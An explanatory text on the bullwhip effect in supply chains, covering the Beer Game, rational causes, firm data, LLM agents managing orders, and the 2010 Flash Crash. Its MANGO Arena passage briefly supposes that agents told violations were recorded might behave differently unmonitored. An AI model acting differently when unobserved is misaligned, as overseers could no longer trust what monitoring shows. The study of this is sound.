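order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × goods on order)

Here a is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct at once, and b is the share of the goods already on order that the player takes into account. Both should be about 1. Sterman fitted the rule to each player, and on average it explained 71% of the variation in orders. The average b was only 0.34, and just five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of what they had on order. He compares these players to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

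The delays and the lack of information made amplification likely, but a careful player could still damp the disturbance. One factory's player corrected 65% of any shortfall each week and ignored the beer already brewing. Brewing took three weeks, so the player ordered the same missing beer several times before any of it arrived. The distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases and the factory's rose from 4 to 50, a gain of 2.9. On another team, the factory's player counted everything on order and corrected 35% of the shortfall each week. That factory had a gain of 0.85, although its distributor's orders had peaked at 50 cases.

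After the game, Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought shoppers had bought. Most drew a wave that peaked between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. Many blamed the shoppers and said that better forecasts would have helped. But a player who ignores goods already on order would order too much even with a perfect forecast.

Sterman thinks that the same error may arise across a whole market even when professional managers keep track of their own orders, because they don't know what their competitors have ordered. In commercial construction, for example, many developers may respond to the same shortage of offices without knowing how many buildings the others have planned. The market can then end up with too many offices even if every developer has good records.

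### Why rational firms amplify

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) shows that the bullwhip effect can arise even when no one makes a mistake. The paper starts with a firm that does not need to forecast from past sales, can get unlimited supply after a fixed delay, pays no fixed cost to place an order and buys at a constant price. The firm's best policy is to bring its stock plus goods on order back to the same target every period. Each order then equals the previous period's sales, so orders vary exactly as much as sales and the bullwhip ratio is 1. If any one of these conditions is dropped, the firm's best policy can be to place orders that vary more than its sales.

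**Forecasting.** Suppose high sales in one period make high sales in the next more likely. When sales rise, a retailer must replace what it has sold and raise its target stock, because it expects to sell more before new goods arrive. Lee and colleagues derive the order size that minimizes the retailer's costs in this case. If the correlation between one period's sales and the next is 0.5, goods take two periods to arrive and sales rise from their usual 100 to 110, the retailer should order about 119. The variance of its orders is then 2.6 times that of its sales. With no delivery delay, the ratio would still be 1.75.

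**Batching.** Placing and shipping an order costs money, so firms may order once a week instead of every day. Suppose 20 shops each sell about 10 units a day, with a typical fluctuation of 3, and each orders once every five working days. The supplier receives orders for an average of 200 units a day, whichever days the shops choose. If four shops order each day, the supplier's daily orders fluctuate by about 13 units. They fluctuate by 90 if the shops choose their days at random, and by 400 if all the shops choose the same day. Such synchronisation is common in practice. Many factories plan by the month, and some of their suppliers receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week.

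When a manufacturer runs short, it may ration its product by giving each buyer a share in proportion to the size of its order. A retailer that needs 100 units and expects to get half of what it asks for has a reason to order 200. The other retailers reason the same way, so the manufacturer receives orders for more than they need. Lee and colleagues prove that inflating its order is each retailer's best response to what the others do. General Motors removes this incentive by allocating scarce cars according to dealers' past sales.

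**Price changes.** If a supplier's price moves up and down, a retailer spends least by stocking up when the price is low. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a retailer fills its stock to 100 units at the low price and then orders nothing until fewer than 30 are left. A supplier can prevent this by keeping its price steady, although some retailers resisted when Procter & Gamble did so.

In each of these cases the manager does what is best for her own firm, so better training would not help. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend changing contracts, prices and the flow of information. They also explain the Beer Game differently. Sterman's players didn't know what shoppers would buy, so it made some sense for them to treat a rise in orders as a sign of more to come. Lee and colleagues accept that players also neglect goods they have ordered but not yet received, but suspect that rational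 forecasting may drive much of the effect.

### Amplification without the four causes

In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2003) tested this explanation by removing the need to forecast. They told all 44 players that shoppers would buy 0 to 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely, and kept this on a board throughout the game. Prices were constant, players could order any amount at no fixed cost, and no customers competed for the same beer. Under these conditions, theory predicts no amplification.

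Yet the variance of orders rose from one player to the next in 82% of cases. The factories' orders varied 5.4 times as much as the retailers', almost the same ratio as in Sterman's games. All 44 players gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock, on average only about an eighth as much. Members of a professional association of operations managers showed the same patterns. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) notes that language-model agents also undercount goods on order.

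The theoretical prediction assumes that every player follows the best policy and expects the others to do the same. A player who distrusts the rest of the team may have good reason to hold some extra stock, so some of the remaining amplification may not be a mistake. Ignoring almost all the stock that has been ordered but has not yet arrived is harder to justify.

The experiment shows that mistakes alone can cause the bullwhip effect, and Lee and colleagues' proofs show that it can also occur without them. Correcting one cause can therefore leave the others in place. Software that counts goods already on order would avoid the players' main error, but it would still amplify swings in demand if it forecast from recent orders.

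### Sharing information about demand

Chen and colleagues calculate how much amplification forecasting causes by itself. In their model, a firm estimates average demand from its last p periods of sales. Its goods take L periods to arrive, so its target is L times this average. Each period, the newest sales figure enters the average and the oldest drops out, which changes the target by L/p times the difference between them. The firm replaces what it has just sold and adds this change:

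order = (1 + L/p) × newest sales − (L/p) × oldest sales

If sales in different periods are independent, the variance of the orders divided by the variance of the sales is:

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

This is a lower bound, because a firm that also adjusts its safety stock as its estimates change can amplify more. With L = 2 and p = 10, the ratio is 1.48, which corresponds to a gain of 1.22, close to the average of 1.23 for the cars in the road test. In a chain of four such firms, each forecasting from its customer's orders, the ratios multiply to at least 4.8 relative to final demand.

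One common remedy is to let every firm see what shoppers buy. The firms then all make the same forecast, and the fourth firm's ratio depends on the sum of the lead times instead of the product of the firms' ratios. Putting the total lead time of 8 into the formula gives a ratio of 3.9. Sharing sales data keeps the firms from reacting to each other's forecasts, but the fourth firm still has to plan for eight periods of demand, so it multiplies every change in the estimated average by eight.

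| Lead time per firm (L) | Periods averaged (p) | One firm | Four firms without sharing | Four firms with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.48 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.50 | 39 | 13 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.11 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Sharing helps most when lead times are long. When they are short, averaging over more periods reduces the ratio much more than sharing does. Average demand never changes in this model, so the whole effect comes from firms reacting to chance variation. In practice, a firm that averages over 40 periods would be slow to notice a lasting change in demand.

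To test a different kind of information sharing, Croson and Donohue repeated their experiment with 44 new players who could see the stock and backlog of everyone on their team. The variance of orders still rose in 69% of links, and players neglected goods on order about as much as before. But orders from distributors and factories became significantly steadier, while those from retailers and wholesalers did not. Croson and Donohue think the players further up the chain overreacted less because they could anticipate their customers' needs.

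### Evidence from real firms

Case studies have found the bullwhip effect in supply chains for pasta, soup and toys, but researchers are more likely to publish a case that shows it. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) covers whole American industries, comparing the variance of what they took in or produced with the variance of their sales. Wholesale industries amplified the variation in their sales, but most retail and manufacturing industries did not. Manufacturers also did not face much more volatile demand than retailers, although they would if swings in orders grew at every stage.

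*Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) examined the quarterly accounts of 4,297 individual American companies from 1974 to 2008 and found that about 65% had orders that varied more than their sales. On average, the variance of a firm's orders exceeded that of its sales by 15.8%, though the median was only 6.7%. The variance of orders was 29% higher than that of sales on average for electronics makers, but 27% lower for general merchandise stores.

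Seasonality explains part of the difference between the two studies. A toy maker can build up stock in the autumn because it knows Christmas is coming, which makes its production steadier than its sales. An unexpected rise in sales has the opposite effect, because the firm must replace what it sold and may also raise its forecast. Bray and Mendelson report that 39 of the 75 industries Cachon and colleagues studied amplified swings in demand when the seasonal pattern was included, and 61 did when it was removed.

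Seasonal swings make up a larger share of the variance in an industry's totals than in a single firm's figures, because they coincide across firms while firm-specific surprises partly cancel. Suppose an industry has 100 firms, and each firm's sales have a variance of 1 from seasonal swings and 4 from surprises that affect that firm alone. Each firm halves the seasonal variance in its orders and raises the rest by half, so its orders have a variance of 0.5 + 6 = 6.5, which is 30% more than the variance of 5 in its sales. Adding the 100 firms together multiplies the seasonal variance by 10,000 but the variance from surprises by only 100. Total sales then have a variance of 10,400 and total orders only 5,600, so the industry appears to smooth demand even though every firm amplifies it.

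When Bray and Mendelson combined the firms in their data into broader and broader industries, the average amplification fell from 15.8% to 5.5%, then to 1.2%, and finally to −1.7%. Combining products and weeks has a similar effect, according to *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail*, which used weekly records of single products. Quarterly company accounts may therefore also hide some amplification.

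The firm-level figures are the better guide to whether individual firms amplify. But the industry figures are not simply wrong, because a supplier that serves a whole industry benefits when its customers' surprises cancel out.

If four firms in a row each amplified by Bray and Mendelson's average of 15.8%, the ratio relative to final demand would be only 1.8, far less than in the Beer Game. But *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data*, which links American firms to their major customers, estimates an average ratio of 1.90 across a single link. The size of the effect evidently depends heavily on how researchers measure it. It may also have changed, since Bray and Mendelson found that average amplification was a third lower after 1994 than before. Better information technology could explain the fall, but their data do not establish the cause.

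### Order smoothing and its cost in stock

A firm can also make its orders steadier than its sales by correcting only part of any shortfall each period. Suppose sales vary independently from period to period around an average the firm knows, and goods take two periods to arrive. Each period the firm orders that average plus a fraction f of the gap between its target and its stock, counting goods on order as stock. The variance of its orders divided by the variance of its sales is then f / (2 − f), which is below 1 when f is below 1. However, the firm's stock has to absorb the variation that it no longer passes on through its orders.

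| Share of the gap corrected each period (f) | Bullwhip ratio, compared with the firm's sales | Typical swing in stock, compared with full correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.56 |

Correcting half the gap cuts the variance of orders by two thirds and makes stock only 5% more variable. Further smoothing brings smaller gains, requires much more safety stock, and is risky when average demand changes. If demand rises by four cases a week and the firm doesn't update its average, correcting a tenth of the gap leaves its stock and goods on order 40 cases below target.

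In Bray and Mendelson's model, a firm should smooth if uneven production is expensive compared with having too much or too little stock, and may do better to amplify if the reverse is true. Goods that keep for a long time favour smoothing, because extra stock is cheap to hold. As with a longer time headway on the road, the one who smooths bears a burden while those further along the chain get much of the benefit.

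Chen and Samroengraja show in *Order volatility and supply chain costs* that a policy that makes a factory's orders less volatile does not necessarily reduce the supply chain's total costs. In their model, a factory with limited capacity supplies several shops, and larger shipments are cheaper to transport per unit.

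## Supply chains run by language-model agents

Human players of the Beer Game amplify changes in demand partly because they forget about beer they have already ordered. Researchers have put a language-model agent in charge of each of the four firms. The agents often have lower costs than human players, but many still amplify disturbances, even though a computer program can keep perfect track of its orders. They also create new disturbances, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input.

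An agent counts as well-behaved here if it follows the rules of the game and tries to achieve the goal in its instructions, which is usually to keep costs low. An agent can meet this definition at any level of skill.

### Lower costs, but large differences between runs

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model for all four firms in each game. Every week, each agent reads its own firm's stock, backlog, latest delivery and incoming order, and replies with the number of cases to order. Shoppers' purchases double once, early in the game, as in Sterman's games.

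Eleven teams of students at Georgia Tech spent $3,207 on average over 20 weeks. The best agents spent $652, or 80% less. They ran on a very small open model from the Qwen family, could see what shoppers bought each week and had a limit on their spending. Without this help they spent $728. (The text of the paper calls the model Qwen-3 4B, but the table with these results calls it Qwen2.5 3B.)

The 80% figure overstates the agents' advantage, because four student teams that spent between $4,700 and $8,800 raise the average. Compared with the median team, which spent $1,735, the agents saved 62%. The best team spent $696, close to the agents' average. The agents did better mainly because they avoided the very high costs that some student teams ran up.

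Older models did much worse than the students. GPT-4o mini spent $7,093 on average and Llama 3.3 70B spent $11,743, while the newer GPT-5 mini spent $2,142. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases, so they were not well-behaved even in the narrow sense.

Long and colleagues then ran a 25-week game 30 times for each of three models, with the same instructions and demand every time. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the cost as a share of the mean.

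| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |

With GPT-5 mini, the worst run cost more than twice the average, although the game was the same each time. The student teams' costs varied more, by about 93% of their mean in the 20-week game. But each student team had different members, whereas a company that runs the same software twice would expect similar results.

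### Measuring agent bullwhip

The usual bullwhip ratio measures how much a firm's orders vary from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues instead pick one week and measure how much the firm's order varies across the 30 runs. They define two ratios. One compares neighbouring firms in the same week:

Ψ = variance of a firm's order across runs / variance of its customer's order across runs

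The other compares the same firm in successive weeks:

Φ = variance of next week's order across runs / variance of this week's order across runs

Agent bullwhip occurs when either ratio is above 1. Suppose that in week 15 the retailer orders 7, 8 or 9 cases, each in a third of the runs, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 or 12, also each in a third. The wholesaler's orders differ from 8 by four times as much as the retailer's do, so their variance is 16 times as large and Ψ is 16.

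In the runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders differed little between runs, but the differences grew from firm to firm up the chain. They also grew over time within each firm. An agent that happens to order a few extra cases early in the game later has more stock than in other runs, which changes the decisions that it and its supplier face.

Some of the variation in a firm's orders comes from demand and some from the agents' own decisions. Long and colleagues separate them with a standard identity:

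variance of orders = variance of the average order across demand histories + average variance between runs with the same demand history

For example, suppose a wholesaler orders either 6 or 14 cases when demand is high, and either 2 or 10 when it is low, with all four orders equally likely. Its average order is 10 when demand is high and 6 when it is low, so demand contributes a variance of 4. At each level of demand, the order is always 4 above or below the average, which contributes a variance of 16. The agents' decisions therefore account for four fifths of the total variance of 20. Sharing sales data with every firm would directly reduce only the fifth that comes from demand.

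To isolate the agents' effect, Long and colleagues kept shoppers' purchases at four cases every week. The agents' orders still differed between runs, and the differences again grew over time and further up the chain. Unlike the cars in the road test, the agents produced this variation without an outside disturbance.

A simplified model in the paper's appendix shows how such decisions add up. Each firm forecasts demand with a running average that gives a weight λ to its customer's newest order. It then orders enough to bring its stock and goods on order up to a target, which is θ times the forecast plus a random error. If the error is one case too high this week, the firm orders one case too many, and one too few next week when it returns to the right target. Errors with a variance of 1 therefore add 2 to the variance of its orders. At each firm further up, variance from either source grows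 by a factor of at least:

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

The table applies the model to a chain of four firms with a lead time of three weeks, for which θ is usually 4. Demand and each firm's errors both have a variance of 1. The last two columns give the smallest possible contributions to the variance of the factory's orders.

| Weight on the newest order (λ) | Growth per firm (Γ) | Variance from demand | Variance from agents' errors |
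|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.31 | 120 | 103 |
| 0.05 | 1.44 | 4.3 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 1.4 | 9.0 |

Firms that change their forecasts slowly barely amplify demand, but their errors still accumulate because each firm adds new ones. Long and colleagues do not suggest that language models follow this formula. In the mathematical model, firms can also place negative orders, which the game forbids.

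### Majority votes

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use its most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 samples for every order. The orders still varied widely between runs and were sometimes extreme. Using the median answer gave similar results.

Long and colleagues conclude that the models order badly, for instance by overreacting to backlogs or neglecting goods in transit, and that asking again only repeats the same poor reasoning. This can't be the full explanation, because some randomness must remain after the vote. An agent that made exactly the same mistake every time would produce 30 identical runs.

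This could happen, for example, if the model is almost equally likely to choose either of two orders. If it chooses one 55% of the time and the other 45%, the less likely order still wins about 38% of votes with 10 samples and 16% with 100, when a coin toss settles ties. The supply chain then amplifies the difference between runs with different winning orders, and bad ordering makes that difference grow faster.

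### Spending caps and training

Long and colleagues tested two remedies that worked much better than voting. The simpler one, a guardrail, caps an agent's total spending at twice the total customer demand. It requires no training and mainly prevents panic buying, in which an agent that has run out of stock places a huge order. For Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game, the cap reduced average cost by 22% and the highest cost by 45%.

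In the 20-week games, a budget limit cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for the Qwen model, which had less room to improve. The limit may matter more in longer games, where instability has more time to grow. Setting the limit requires a reasonable estimate of total demand. If demand unexpectedly tripled, a limit of twice the expected demand would stop the agents from meeting it.

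The other remedy is reinforcement learning. At each step, the training program runs several games, compares their costs and adjusts the model so that it is more likely to repeat the decisions that led to lower costs. In the practice games, demand varied randomly around an average of 5 to 20 cases a week. A single model learned from the decisions of all four firms. For the test, each firm received its own copy, with information only about that firm.

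The designers had to choose whose costs to count and over which weeks. They tried rewarding each decision according to the costs of the whole chain or of the agent's own firm, and either over the whole game or only from the week of the decision onwards. The best results came from counting the firm's own costs from that week on:

reward for an order in week t = −(the firm's costs in week t + its costs in week t + 1 + ... + its costs in the final week)

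The program then compares this reward with those for the same firm and week in the other practice games. Suppose a wholesaler's costs from week 10 onwards average $300, with a standard deviation of $50. If they are only $250 in one game, its week-10 order scores +1, and training makes such an order more likely. Only later costs count, so that an order isn't penalized for a backlog that already existed.

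| Version of Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Variation between runs | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Untrained, with a spending cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| One model trained on all four firms | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The trained model's variation is slightly higher than the capped model's as a percentage but smaller in dollars, at about $124 against $148. Adding the cap to the trained model brought only a small further improvement.

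Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's costs and decisions. Compared with untrained agents, these agents' orders varied a little less between runs, but extreme orders remained and average costs went up.

Long and colleagues see this as evidence that agents need feedback from the whole supply chain. But the best version of the shared training also rewarded each firm for its own costs. The main difference was that one model learned from the experience of all four firms, including what happens to a supplier that receives erratic orders. The separate models may also have done worse because each had only a quarter as many decisions to learn from and had to adapt to three partners that were also changing. The experiment does not separate these explanations. If shared experience explains the result, rival firms could benefit from training a model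 together without agreeing to minimise their joint costs.

Changes to the agents' information and instructions had mixed effects. Showing every agent what shoppers were currently buying lowered costs for all four models tested, by 7% to 38%. Adding five weeks of sales history and an analysis of it lowered GPT-4o mini's costs further, but stronger models had higher costs than when they saw only current purchases. Rewording the goal as minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs reduced GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%, but raised costs by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for the Qwen model.

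### Agents that keep the rules and still amplify

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models from late 2026 in a supply chain of a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. Customers buy 12 units per period, give or take 3, and orders take three periods to arrive. Firms may not order more than 60 units at a time, spend more cash than they have, or make secret payments. In half the games, a fire stops the supplier's production for three periods. Each model made 288 decisions over six games of 12 periods.

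The agents mostly behaved well. Two of the models broke a rule once each and the third did so seven times, almost always by placing an order it could not pay for. Amar's keyword searches of the agents' messages found no proposals for secret payments. The chains met at least 94% of customer demand in every game. However, the agents were told that violations would be recorded, so they might behave differently if they were not monitored.

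Their orders were far less steady. The table gives bullwhip ratios relative to final customer demand, averaged over three games. For comparison, Amar ran a textbook policy that orders up to a target based on a forecast, and a rule that passes on each incoming order unchanged.

| Who places the orders | Retailer, no fire | Supplier, no fire | Supplier, with fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that passes on each order | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
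| Textbook policy | 5.8 | 41 | 120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130 | 179 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52 | 110 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13 | 85 |

The textbook policy is a weak baseline because it amplifies demand by adjusting its forecast after every order, as the forecasting firms do in Chen and colleagues' model. The rule that passes on orders also met all customer demand, and it produced almost no amplification until the fire.

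Much of the agents' amplification came from ordering in batches. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions. One typical retailer run by Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. These orders averaged 10.5 units, not far below demand, but the retailer's supplier saw them repeatedly stop and resume. Placing an order was free in this game, so batching saved no money. In five of six comparisons, the chains run by language models also ended with less money than those run by the fixed rules.

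Amar then repeated the games for two of the models with the same customer demand and settings. Under Luna, the supplier's bullwhip ratio rose from 8 to 134 in one game with the fire and fell from 94 to 28 in another. The average over the three games with the fire rose from 36 in the first run to 85 in the second. None of these games had technical failures, so the differences came from variation in the model's answers.

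Three games are therefore too few to rank the models or to measure the effect of the fire. In the first round, the factory's ratio under Luna was about the same with and without the fire, although failed calls affected some of the games without it. In the second round, the fire appeared to increase the ratio sixfold. In both rounds, Luna and DeepSeek amplified demand more than the rule that passes on orders, and DeepSeek amplified it more than the textbook policy at every firm. Amar did not rerun GLM.

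Failed model calls also caused disturbances in the experiment. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed to produce an answer, and the software treated each one as an order for zero units. Seven calls still failed after Amar raised the limit on answer length, because the model used up its allowance on reasoning and never gave a number. In a real supply chain, such a failure would look to the supplier like a sudden loss of demand. Repeating the firm's previous order might be a safer default.

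### One stronger agent among weaker ones

If these failures come from weak reasoning, better models should help. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 with two stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. They ran each arrangement 32 times, with demand that varied as in Croson and Donohue's experiment.

When all four firms switched to the stronger model, the median variance of orders fell from 18.7 to 12.3 for DeepSeek and from 23.1 to 13.9 for GPT. The variance of demand was about 6.7, so the stronger models still amplified it.

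Jiang and colleagues then gave the stronger model to just one firm. This helped a little when that firm was the retailer. When it was any of the three firms further up the chain, the stronger agent reduced its own firm's costs but increased the variance of orders and the chain's total cost. They describe the agents as self-interested, but each agent's task in the game was to minimise its own costs.

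They suggest that a firm far from shoppers sees only distorted demand, and that a stronger agent responds to the distortion more forcefully. Like people, the agents also gave too little weight to goods already on order. That would make overreaction more likely, but the experiment does not show that this is why one stronger agent does harm.

Letting all agents see each other's stock and backlogs lowered the variance of orders. With GPT-5 at every firm, for example, the mean variance fell from 31.4 to 13.7. Long and colleagues, however, found that information about stock and goods in transit often made the bullwhip effect worse. The two studies used different models and demand patterns, and neither explains the disagreement. A company would have to test whether sharing stock data steadies its own agents.

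### A typhoon warning that reaches every firm

Joo and colleagues tested more capable models from late 2026: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol, all with little time to reason. They gave each agent a description of how demand varied, the quantity it had on order and instructions to minimise the cost of the whole chain.

Under normal conditions, these agents did not produce a bullwhip effect. On average, orders at every firm varied less than shoppers' demand. But the chains still cost more to run than they would have with a simple order-up-to policy, by 4% with Terra, 16% with Sol, 44% with Opus and 77% with Sonnet. The Opus and Sonnet chains cost so much mainly because they held more stock than they needed.

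The researchers then added a port through which the importer receives its goods from an overseas factory. On day 11, all four firms receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for three days, starting on day 17. On day 15, an update raises the probability to 70% or lowers it to 30%. The importer normally sells four units a day, so its expected shortage at the first warning is 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units. Goods take four days to arrive, so only orders it places on days 11 and 12 can arrive before day 17.

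In simulations with fixed ordering rules, preparing for a shortage helps only a little at best. If only the importer adds a reserve, the best size is half the expected shortage, which lowers the chain's expected cost by about 1%. If every firm adds a reserve equal to the expected shortage, the cost rises by about 10%, because the retailer and wholesaler draw stock away from the importer just before its own supply stops. The shared warning leads the firms to order at the same time, even though adding a reserve seems prudent to each of them.

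Three of the four models, Sol, Sonnet and Opus, overreacted. During the warning, their chains ordered between 1.8 and 3.3 times as much extra stock as a chain whose importer prepared for the expected shortage. The retailers and wholesalers in these chains stocked up too, although the port does not supply them directly. A typical reason, given by a Sonnet retailer, was "to build a small buffer".

The warning raised the average cost of every language-model chain, by about 3% with Terra, 4% with Sol, 7% with Opus and 16% with Sonnet. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but those for Opus and Sonnet appeared in all ten demand histories tested. Even when the port did close, the warning did not help any of the four models on average.

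Sonnet lost the most, although Opus ordered more extra stock during the warning, possibly because Sonnet largely ignored goods on order. At two firms, its agents counted at most 27% of these goods, and at the other two they ordered more when more goods were already on the way. The other models counted 47% to 90%, while Sterman's players counted 34%. While the port was closed, Sonnet's wholesaler kept ordering from an importer that could not restock, and the importer's backlog tripled. Comparing four models cannot prove the cause. Joo and colleagues propose testing it directly by showing each agent a single figure that combines its stock, backlog and goods on order.

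### Good behaviour and poor stock control

Most of these agents were well-behaved in the sense that they followed the rules and tried to do what their instructions asked, but many were bad at managing stock.

Language-model agents have this weakness even when they work alone. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 leading models each run the buying desk of a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. Only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412. The best, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, while a scripted policy based on expert practice made $10,795. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model had written down its own demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount.

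These models usually bought too little, whereas agents in the Beer Game often order far too much, so the two errors may have different causes. Earlier tests found other human-like biases. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), which tests a firm's decisions without a supply chain, three models tended to order close to average demand even when a larger or smaller order would have been more profitable. *AIM-Bench* (2025) reports similar biases in most of the models it tested.

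Individual mistakes therefore cause part of the instability in these supply chains, so the chains are a less pure example of collective instability than the cars, which held their gaps as designed. But better stock control would not remove all of the instability. Amar's textbook policy has none of the agents' odd batching and still amplifies demand 41-fold, and a reserve that is sensible for one firm becomes costly when every firm builds one.

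Agents can also make the group less stable by following reasonable instructions. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran Beer Games with older models. They told some agents to prioritize keeping a safe level of stock and others to balance the costs of stock and backlog. The cautious agents produced the most amplification and the balanced ones the least. Yet telling an agent never to run out of stock would be a normal instruction for a manager to give.

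Stronger models have clearly reduced costs, and the capable models in Joo and colleagues' study did not amplify ordinary demand. It is harder to tell how much of that improvement came from the models themselves, because Joo's agents knew the pattern of demand and could see their goods on order, while Amar's small models played a much shorter game in which only the retailer received a forecast. The newer studies also did not repeat Long and colleagues' test of 30 identical runs, so they provide little evidence of how consistent the strongest models are.

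A language model can also write an ordering policy once, which ordinary software then applies. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) explores this approach. A fixed policy gives the same order whenever the situation is the same, so it removes the variation caused by agents' random decisions, but it can still amplify changes in demand.

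## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 40 minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had lost about 9%, and no news that afternoon could explain both the fall and the recovery. Computer programs did much of the trading, and their owners had designed them separately.

In this section, a trader, whether a human or a program, is well-behaved if it follows its own strategy and obeys market rules. Most of the traders described here meet this definition, but one later pleaded guilty to fraud.

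### Forty minutes in the market

The standard account comes from a joint investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Their staff released the main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the findings at length and tests part of them. The two are not fully independent, because the regulators drew on an early version of the paper and all four authors had worked for the CFTC.

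The crash began in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts that track an index of 500 large American companies. The buyer gains when the index rises, and the seller gains when it falls. Each contract was worth about $55,000. Investors who own shares can hedge by selling these futures, so that if the market falls, gains on the futures offset losses on the shares.

Bad economic and political news from Europe had already made prices volatile that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had needed more than five hours for an earlier sale of this size, when its methods also considered price and time.

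The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold only small positions, briefly. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought the cheaper futures and sold either shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This passed some of the selling on to the stock market.

By 2:41 the high-frequency traders had started to sell what they had bought. Over the next four minutes the E-mini fell by about 3%. Few other buyers appeared, and the high-frequency traders began passing contracts among themselves. According to the regulators, these traders accounted for more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 contracts.

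At 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini market totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, as they do automatically when the next trades would move the price by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction set a new price at 2:45:33, the market steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its price before the fall.

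Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Some investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a set level, and there were now few buyers for those shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Some shares sold for a penny because the only buy orders left were stub quotes, which are placeholder orders priced so far from the market that nobody had expected them to be used.

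### The suspected feedback loop

The selling program treated volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. This is sensible on most days, because heavy trading usually means many willing buyers. But when one fast trader sells a contract to another, who sells it to a third, each sale adds to volume even though nobody has agreed to keep the contract.

The regulators' account therefore describes a feedback loop. The program sells to fast traders, who soon resell. Their trading raises volume, and the program responds by selling faster, adding contracts to a market where buyers are already reluctant. Prices fall, which makes the remaining buyers even more cautious.

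An invented example shows how strong the feedback loop through trading volume could be. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's total volume. At first, each contract the program sells changes hands once. From minute 1, fast traders pass each contract along, so it changes hands six times within the minute.

| Minute (illustration) | Contracts the program sells | Total volume |
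|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 11,000 |
| 1 | 990 | 15,900 |
| 2 | 1,430 | 18,600 |
| 3 | 1,670 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 20,800 |
| Eventually | 1,960 | 21,700 |

The program ends up selling twice as fast, although the other investors trade as much as before. Its selling rate then levels off because the gain around the loop, 0.09 × 6 = 0.54, is less than 1. The selling would grow without limit only if each contract changed hands more than 11 times a minute.

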